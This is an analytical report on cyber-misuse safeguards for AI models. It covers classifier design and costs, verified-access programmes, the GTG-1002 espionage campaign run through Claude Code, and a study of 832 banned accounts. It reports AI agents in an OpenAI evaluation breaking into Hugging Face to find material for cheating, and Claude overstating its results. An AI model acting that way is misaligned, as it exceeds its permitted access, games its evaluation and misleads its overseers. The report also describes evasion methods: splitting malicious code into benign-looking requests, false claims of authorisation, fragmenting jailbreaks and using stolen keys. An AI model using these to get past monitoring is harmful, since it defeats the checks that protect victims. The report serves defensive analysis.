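| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
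| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than they help defenders, though defenders do have uses for some of them. For example, a tester may need to know whether an attacker could get past the company's antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because the work they involve can do great harm and often appears in real attacks.

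Security professionals make high-risk dual-use requests as part of their daily work, and only authorisation distinguishes these requests from an intruder's. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block them until the company has better ways to limit this work to people it trusts.

The line between high-risk and low-risk requests is least stable for vulnerability finding. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. The same flaw can move from high-risk to low-risk as competing models improve. A classifier also has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before the model has found it.

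Low-risk requests are mostly defensive but could still help an attacker choose a target. Benign requests improve security with little or no chance of abuse, and Anthropic considers any block on them a likely mistake.

OpenAI sorts security requests to GPT-5.3-Codex into three main categories: low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. A request counts as harmful when it would enable unauthorised or destructive acts on someone else's system, such as stealing credentials or running malware. The two companies classify some activities differently. OpenAI counts large-scale scanning as high-risk, whereas Anthropic lists scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk.

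Anthropic and OpenAI also chose different defaults. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, logged-in users could use its advanced cyber capabilities under monitoring, and those who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep that access. Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block high-risk work from the start.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, especially about requests close to the line between permitted and prohibited. Anthropic therefore sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests on the permitted side too, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

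A wider margin blocks more misuse but also more legitimate work. Suppose customers send 10,000 legitimate security requests and 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, a hypothetical classifier blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 200 of the legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 95 harmful requests and 1,500 legitimate ones. The wider margin blocks 15 more harmful requests and 1,300 more legitimate ones, or about 87 additional legitimate requests for each additional harmful one.

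Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the model could help an attacker. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models. OpenAI in effect widens the margin for individual accounts it considers higher-risk. It also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes too much compute if most exchanges are harmless. In two-stage classification, a check that needs little compute runs on every exchange, and a model that needs more examines only the exchanges the first check flags. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex works this way.

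In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation this design saves at Anthropic. They started with a system that had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers had fooled it by scattering pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in coded language. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more computation.

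They next put a smaller classifier in front of the main one, using about a third as much compute. It passed about 10% of traffic to the main classifier. The first classifier can flag some harmless exchanges because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two stages together use about 0.43 units (1/3 + 0.10), and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

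In the final version, the first stage needs almost no extra computation. It is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, which are numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, so the computation needed fell to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of what the two-classifier version used. For the exchanges sent to the classifier, the system combines both scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

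| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of customer traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

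The final system therefore uses about one-fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. An earlier version, published in 2025, refused 0.38%. At the newer rate, a provider with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the system wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of all traffic. The figures for weaknesses are less certain because testers found only one in the final system, after about 198,000 attempts.

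These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers have reason to discuss. Programmers routinely ask about passwords, encryption and vulnerabilities, so a cyber classifier with the same design would probably pass more traffic to its second stage and block more legitimate requests.

OpenAI's first stage checks whether the topic is cybersecurity, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI's reasoning monitor should therefore receive most of the security work that honest defenders do, and it has to distinguish that work from attacks.

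The second stage can still fail. In one test of OpenAI's monitor, attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many forbidden requests. They found six that worked on all six test prompts. In another test, they spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful material that the monitor would let through, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work but launched GPT-5.3-Codex anyway, relying partly on its other safeguards.

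### Verified access

Because attackers also claim in prompts to be authorised testers, both companies relax their safeguards only for security professionals who have verified their identity.

| Access level | Who can apply | Examples of work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits |
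| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits |

Verification can greatly expand the security work that Anthropic allows. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Red Team Access covers the development of offensive tools, much of which Fable 5's classifiers should block as prohibited. Anthropic forbids a shorter list of activities at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. The programme covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so a verified tester has to switch models.

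Anthropic doesn't accept every applicant it can identify. It considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and is more cautious about organisations whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies. It reviews each applicant for Specialized Access with the US government.

A verified account would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key.

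OpenAI began verifying security professionals in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and now calls the programme Daybreak. Members' requests get the standard safeguards unless they switch on the relaxed ones. Blue relaxes the safeguards on models such as GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra. An organisation needs Red to get fewer refusals from Astra, and Red also offers models trained for security work. When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave only a small group of testers full access to the model's cyber capabilities. The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's verified-access programme, according to Fortune (2026).

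The two OpenAI levels, Blue and Red, differ greatly in what they permit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test that used requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%.

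Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 2.0% suggests that nearly all of these refusals come from the model's own training. The test didn't cover routine work such as analysing logs, so Blue may still be useful to defenders.

### Consequences for the account

A blocked request can also affect how the provider treats the account. OpenAI uses its categories to decide which accounts human reviewers should examine first. It may act against high-risk dual-use work if the requests escalate towards harm. Verified members can lose access if they often seek help with harmful actions.

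According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), after repeated flags OpenAI could reroute all of a GPT-5.3-Codex user's requests, not just the suspicious ones, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The user then had to verify their identity or wait for OpenAI to lift the restriction. A developer whose ordinary work kept triggering the classifier could therefore lose the better model for unrelated tasks too.

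Members of Anthropic's verified access programme normally have to let the company retain their data, and by default, a person must review any automated flags. Anthropic says Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, so it limits the programme there to organisations that are exempt from data retention. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

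### The cost to defenders

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat.

Hugging Face's security team first tried using leading commercial AI models to help analyse its logs, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruders used to control their programs, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

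The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. A company without the hardware or skill to run its own model might not have had that option.

Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking this work on Fable was a false positive by the company's own rules. It may have happened because an incident responder has to submit the attacker's code to ask what it did. Anthropic also lists malware reverse engineering as benign for Fable 5, yet in October it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by unverified users.

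Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, calls this the "safety penalty". It argues that safeguards slow defenders down while attackers use models without restrictions. It advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests and to consider sending the refused ones to a model they run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing a commercial model on real malicious files before an emergency.

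The Hugging Face case shows that the penalty can be serious, but one incident doesn't show how common it is. Vaughan points to dozens of reports from Codex users whose legitimate work triggered the classifier. Those reports don't show how often this happens either, because users who had no trouble had no reason to file a report.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The case therefore doesn't show that safeguards are useless against attackers. Attackers can download unrestricted models, as Talos argues, but safeguards may still keep them from using the most capable models.

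OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and presents Daybreak as the remedy. Anthropic's fullest reply is *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which doesn't mention Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model, so it offers products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of flaws in the customer's code with suggested fixes. It also promised verified defenders fewer blocks, and Defense Access now covers incident response.

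These measures would help a team that prepares in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is too slow for a company that applies during an attack. A product that returns patches may also be of little use to someone who needs to ask questions about an unfamiliar log.

Hugging Face also preferred running its own model because the logs referred to credentials, and using GLM-5.2 kept both these and the attacker's data on the company's systems. Verified access doesn't address this concern. A member of Anthropic's programme would normally have to send such logs to a provider that retains them, at least until the planned option of customer-controlled storage is available.

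### When part of a program is benign

Fable 5's classifiers should block requests for ransomware. But if a user requests it in parts, the encryption function and the backup script could each pass as general IT administration, which Anthropic classes as benign. Anthropic also prohibits debugging malware, but a classifier can apply that rule only if something in the exchange shows that the code is malware.

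A wider safety margin would do little against harmful code requested in parts. The margin catches requests that look somewhat risky, and a request for an encryption function may look no riskier than thousands of others. To block that request, Anthropic would have to widen the margin until it also blocked people who write backup software.

Such requests would probably not reach the second stage of a two-stage system either. OpenAI's topic check might not classify a backup script as cybersecurity.

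Reading the answer together with the prompt helps when the model has to put the pieces together itself. The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it reassembled the hidden question in its reply. But someone who requests a program in parts can assemble them on their own computer, so no single exchange has to contain the whole program.

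When designing its safeguards, OpenAI found that the most serious cyber risks are "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". For Astra, it improved how its safeguards handle context from other conversations, but it reserves the extra context for high-risk users, so this won't help with someone whose requests have all looked benign. Offline monitoring would have to compare those requests, which is possible only if the provider has kept them.

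## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that intruders were using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Their requests had looked harmless individually, and the pattern became clear only when Anthropic examined many of them together. The main account of the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

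Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing at least 30 breaches, but that is roughly the number of organisations targeted.

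### How people and Claude divided the work

The attackers built a program that gave tasks to Claude Code and tracked the results. A person entered a target, and several instances of Claude worked on it with ordinary security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of these tools were open source, and defenders use them too.

People made the main decisions. They approved the move from scanning a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

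In one example from Anthropic's report, finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it took 1 to 4 hours of Claude's time and 2 to 10 minutes of a person's. In another, extracting and sorting the contents of a database took 2 to 6 hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. Measured in hours, the human share in the two examples would be between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic attributes to people.

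The estimate also leaves out work that Anthropic couldn't observe. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. The operators had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Even so, Klein thinks the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

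### What each task looked like

The framework split each intrusion into technical tasks. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. As with the administrator's network scanner, the model had only the user's word that the work was authorised.

A reviewer with more context could have checked several things that a single request did not reveal:

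| Task | Possible innocent explanation | What more context could show |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network and listing its services | Routine security testing | Whether the same user was scanning many unrelated organisations |
| Checking whether a flaw is exploitable | Deciding which flaws to fix first | Whether the network's owner had agreed |
| Trying passwords on internal systems | Testing how far an intruder could get | Where the passwords came from |
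| Searching a database and ranking what it contains | Showing a client what is exposed | Whose data it was, and what the user did with it |

Authorised testing is a more convincing explanation for the first tasks than for the last. In Anthropic's database example, Claude also created a backdoor account, which would let the attackers return later, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. An authorised tester might create such an account to prove it was possible, but would have little reason to sort a client's data that way.

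Session-level review would have had a good chance of recognising an intrusion, because Claude wrote files that listed the stolen passwords, the data taken and the progress of the attack. It also kept track of its work across sessions lasting several days. Anthropic doesn't explain why its real-time classifiers let these later steps through, or how often they blocked one.

At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested a simpler check, which was to instantly flag any request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). This would have flagged GTG-1002, but also every company that used Claude to test its own security, so most of the flags would have been wrong.

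### What drew Anthropic's attention

Anthropic explains the detection in half a sentence of its report, saying that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered it. Klein similarly told VentureBeat that "only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge."

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the December hearing that Anthropic had several automated systems monitoring for suspicious activity, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise known malicious code. He said one of these systems raised an alert and people began investigating immediately. His written statement is in the same file as the *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), from a Google executive who also testified.

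Graham didn't specify which system it was, and the answer affects what other providers can learn from the case. A classifier might have scored the activity as increasingly suspicious over time. A YARA rule matches particular content, so a single recognisable fragment could have been enough to trigger it. In that case, the attackers' persistence would have helped Anthropic mainly by making such a fragment more likely to appear.

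Suppose each of an attacker's requests independently has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering an alert. An attacker who sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one alert, while one who sends 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. But if a legitimate request has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alert, an honest customer who sends 5,000 requests has a 39% chance of triggering at least one. The number of alerts is more informative than whether there were any, since the attacker who sends 5,000 requests would average five and the honest customer 0.5.

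Anthropic also observed two patterns that a provider can measure without reading any prompts. At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it produced, because it was analysing stolen files.

Anthropic cites these patterns as evidence that the model was working largely on its own, but doesn't claim that either led it to detect the campaign. Neither would be a very precise sign of misuse, because an ordinary coding agent can also send requests faster than a person and read many files to change a few lines.

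The attackers spread their activity over many accounts and routed it through a network that hid its origin. Graham said that separate instances of Claude performed parts of the attacks on different targets, but his description doesn't specify how much of the work any one account contained. If an account held most of the work against one company, account-level review could have revealed the intrusion. If it held only one kind of task, Anthropic would first have had to link it to other accounts.

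Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it connected the accounts. It banned them as it identified them, which suggests that the first alert led to only some of them.

### Two weeks before detection and ten days after

Anthropic didn't specify in its report how long the campaign ran before detection. Graham later told Congress that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. The group may have started using Claude earlier, either to prepare or for attacks that Anthropic couldn't confirm.

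Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken so long. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript, Graham answered that the attackers had hidden the origin of their traffic, split the attacks into parts that looked benign, and falsely claimed that the work was ethical testing.

Anthropic spent another ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. If detection took the full two weeks, an account found only at the end of the investigation could have stayed open for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack.

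Two weeks, or 336 hours, is a long time compared with the speed of the work. In the two examples in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for a total of three to ten hours and a person for at most half an hour, not counting the password collection between the two, for which the report gives no times. The volume and persistence of the activity exposed an operation whose individual requests had passed, but only after Claude had done much of the work the attackers wanted.

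A ban couldn't undo that work. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some networks, and those teams could presumably continue without Claude. The victims therefore needed to know about the intrusions so that they could look for backdoors and change stolen passwords. A group that attacked one organisation instead of 30 would have sent fewer requests, and Anthropic might have detected it later or not at all.

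Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and added ways to detect similar behaviour. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and researching better ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. The company had responded similarly to a case of AI-assisted cybercrime it disclosed that August, by issuing bans and adding a new classifier and a new detection method (Anthropic, 2025).

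Anthropic hasn't published figures on whether the changes after GTG-1002 would detect a similar campaign sooner. Its roadmap includes automated investigations across many users, but these are still only a goal.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Security companies usually publish these when they report an attack. The report also didn't name any victims or include the attackers' prompts or code.

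Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and described standard techniques that existing tools already detect. The Stack quotes a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher dismissed it as marketing, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information.

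Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail. She pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks the model had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Graham told Congress that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers.

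Sharing the indicators privately is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. Partners who have them can search for the same group, and another AI provider might find it among its own customers. A company outside these agreements can't search for the group this way unless Anthropic contacts it directly. Private sharing also doesn't let independent researchers check the public account.

Publishing the indicators, such as internet addresses, might have helped companies find intrusions, but it wouldn't have shown whether Claude did 80% of the work or which of Anthropic's systems raised the alert. An outsider would need Claude's records to check those claims. Publishing those records in full could expose victims' data and help other attackers, but Anthropic could let an independent investigator examine them privately.

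The evidence for Chinese sponsorship is also incomplete. Klein cited links to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited Chinese intelligence. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped during a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything that had led Anthropic to its conclusion.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice. She suggested that the attackers may have wanted publicity. If she is right, the case is weaker evidence about Anthropic's ability to find a group that is trying to hide. But the attackers disguised their traffic and spread it over many accounts, which suggests that they wanted to avoid detection, at least for a while.

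MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry for the campaign. The entry attributes the attacks to a group with a "likely China nexus" and maps Claude's actions to about two dozen techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and creating local accounts. Defenders can use it to compare the campaign with others and check whether their tools cover the same techniques.

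The entry doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account of the campaign, because every technique in the table cites the same source and the wording closely follows Anthropic's report. The catalogue also describes what the attackers did to their victims, so it omits the alert, the connections between accounts and the two weeks before detection.

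## What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts give a broader picture of everyday misuse than a state-backed espionage campaign does.

### From a banned account to a risk score

Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team's investigations. It banned others during the year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to identify specific attack techniques. They don't give the total number of bans.

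Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques mentioned in the summary and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The count excludes any technique that a summary omitted. They report no error rate for either the summaries or the matching.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers.

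Security teams often multiply such components, so a zero in one makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose a reviewer rates each component from 0 to 10, and a user with clear criminal intent (8) has built working malware with Claude's help (9) but has no known victim (0). Multiplication gives 0, while addition gives 17 out of 30. The additive score keeps the case visible before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It could also give an authorised tester a fairly high score for capable work done without bad intent, so someone would still have to check the context.

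### Mostly preparation

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---:|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Misusing Claude Code | 80% |
| Developing malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one compromised machine to others | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

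The median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare their tools and far fewer use it to make decisions inside a victim's network. The figures support this conclusion only as a description of what users asked Claude to do, because they don't show what users did afterwards.

Claude Code users may make up a larger share of the study than of all the people who misuse Claude. This is because Guru and colleagues selected accounts with detailed records, and a coding agent leaves a detailed record of commands and results.

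### Choosing whom to review

In the study, the number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07). If both measures followed bell curves, reviewers who chose the accounts with the most techniques would raise the average risk score of their sample only 27% as much as reviewers who chose those with the highest scores.

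Technical skill was an equally weak guide, with a correlation of 0.28. Skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before calculating this figure. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of the accounts and left the top six in the same order.

The strongest marker was lateral movement (using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network). The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords and installing web shells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely) were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts.

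Lateral movement is a good reason to review an account sooner, but reviewers who relied on it alone would miss most of the serious cases. If each half of the year contributed the same number of accounts, about 370 of the 832 were rated medium risk or higher. Even if all 54 accounts with lateral movement were among them, they would make up only about one in seven. Lateral movement also appears late, when the attacker is already inside a network.

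Part of the ten-point gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. An account that helps an intruder move through a victim's network (lateral movement) is likely to receive points for both the model's contribution and the impact. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid this kind of circularity, but they don't report a similar check for lateral movement.

Guru and colleagues also found no statistically detectable difference in risk between people who used only chat, only the API or only agentic coding tools. But 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so at most about 166 could have been in the chat-only and API-only groups combined, and a real difference could go undetected in groups that small. They attribute the maximum score of GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 campaign, to its use of Claude as an autonomous agent. If agentic use raises the score, chat users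 would have to score higher on something else to reach the same total.

GTG-1002 is also their main evidence that orchestration, the way an attacker chains techniques together, matters more than the techniques themselves. The group used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The explanation is plausible, but they can't test it across all 832 accounts because MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for behaviour such as an agent choosing its own next step.

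### Accounts that nobody caught

All 832 accounts belong to people Anthropic caught, so the study can't show what share of offenders Anthropic catches. A detector that catches 90% of offenders and one that catches 9% could both produce 832 well-documented bans.

The study also has no comparison group of legitimate customers, so it can rank offenders against one another but can't show how well a marker separates them from honest users. If 1,000 authorised testers had used Claude for lateral movement in the same year as the 54 offenders, a reviewer who examined all 1,054 users would have found misuse in about 5% of cases.

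Selection can also distort the correlations. If Anthropic notices an account only when it tries many techniques or does one very alarming thing, accounts that do a few mild things stay out of the data. The remaining accounts with few techniques then tend to be ones that did something serious. This makes the number of techniques look less informative than it would be among all offenders, where the correlation could be higher than 0.27.

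The classifiers help Anthropic find accounts and then help score them. The account of someone who obtained malware through harmless-looking requests would therefore be less likely to be included in the data. Even if Anthropic found the account, the classifiers might contribute little to its score.

Guru and colleagues are expanding Anthropic's classifiers and probes to catch techniques associated with high scores. This should help them find more attackers like the ones they studied. But it will also make next year's banned accounts resemble this year's more closely, even if other attackers behave differently.

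### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a shift towards riskier activity but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it.

The techniques changed much less than the risk ratings, which rose. The median number of techniques stayed at 16 in both halves. Searching for accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2%, while developing tools and other capabilities fell by 12%. These changes suggest more work inside victims' networks.

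The rating threshold may make the change look larger than it was. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by less than 6 points would increase the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. The average could rise that much without any change in the attackers' behaviour if investigators got better at tracing stolen data, because confirmed impact adds to the score.

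Guru and colleagues also say that more attackers are using AI, but their figures don't establish this because they show the mix of accounts in each half of the year, not the total number.

One way to test the rise would be to rescore a random sample from each half, using only evidence that Anthropic's original tools could have found. Guru and colleagues don't describe such a test.

### How Anthropic found later cases

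Anthropic's September 2026 threat report adds details of individual operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so they are even less representative than the 832 accounts. They do give some information about how long operations lasted and how Anthropic found them.

| Operation | Known duration | How Anthropic says it found the operation |
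|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Not explained |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | A month on stolen keys | Not explained |
| Chinese-speaking operators developing exploits | At least a month for one workflow | Not explained |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Not stated | Not explained |
| Developers of an armed drone swarm | Began in mid-May 2026 | Internal investigation |
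| A platform reselling access to virologists | Still active after the first bans | A classifier blocked a request |
| Pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Not stated | A tip from outside researchers |
| Political posts in Kenya | Not stated | A tip from OpenAI |

The gaps are largest for the hacking cases, which would be the most useful for judging how well review of coding traffic works. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold details, since attackers could use them to avoid detection. Still, the virology case shows that a provider can name the first signal without explaining how the detector works. A classifier had blocked all the exchanges about the grant application, but investigators still followed up and found a platform serving dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days.

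In the drone case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the developers, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who opened one of those eight would have had no reason to suspect a weapons project.

Another case provides rare evidence about splitting harmful requests in real use. An Iranian group or individual used free Claude.ai accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build surveillance malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed "less consistently" when the work was split into smaller sessions of harmless-looking web-development tasks.

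This suggests that splitting the requests helped. The same actor made both kinds of request, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it linked the 16 organisations.

None of the report's hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the models with Anthropic's strictest cyber safeguards. Anthropic credits those safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. One observation supports this. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities to train their own model, then switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. But Anthropic could have missed hacking on Fable if a user split a program into harmless requests.

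### When the account belongs to someone else

ShinyHunters affiliates used one of several AI API keys they had stolen during their intrusions to attack the French retail chain. They also used it to probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit, and one of them used it to keep working on a shop for stolen payment cards. All this activity appeared under the name of the company that owned the key.

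Account-level review normally becomes more useful as an account builds up a history, but when an attacker uses a stolen key, most of that history belongs to the victim. The reviewer may see years of legitimate programming followed by a few weeks of intrusion, while the attacker's earlier attempts are in other accounts. Identity checks don't help either, because they identify the key's owner rather than the person using it.

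The hacktivist was even harder to detect. This person collected keys that companies had accidentally exposed and used software to rotate between them, so the attacks blended with the owners' normal traffic. In a month, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

If a hypothetical attacker sends 3,000 malicious requests through his own account, 100% of that account's traffic is malicious. If he sends them through a stolen key whose owner sends 97,000 legitimate requests over the same period, the malicious share falls to 3%. If he spreads them evenly over ten such keys, the share falls to about 0.3% of each account's traffic. A random sample of 100 requests from one of those accounts would contain no malicious requests about 74% of the time.

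Reviewers therefore need to look for changes within an account as well as the account's overall pattern. If a retailer's key is suddenly used to scan other companies' networks, that should stand out from the key's earlier use. Investigators can also look for the same target, tool or internet address under several keys, but that requires comparing accounts whose owners are unconnected.

The key's owner may recognise the problem more easily than the provider, because it knows which projects its developers are working on and may notice unexplained usage on the bill. The system Anthropic has announced for sending misuse flags to business customers would be particularly useful here, because an honest customer can quickly confirm that the activity isn't its own and replace the key. A ban would also stop the intruder, but the customer would lose access too.

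Three weeks is plenty of time for an attacker. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't explain what exposed the stolen AI key, or whether its owner noticed first.

### What OpenAI discloses

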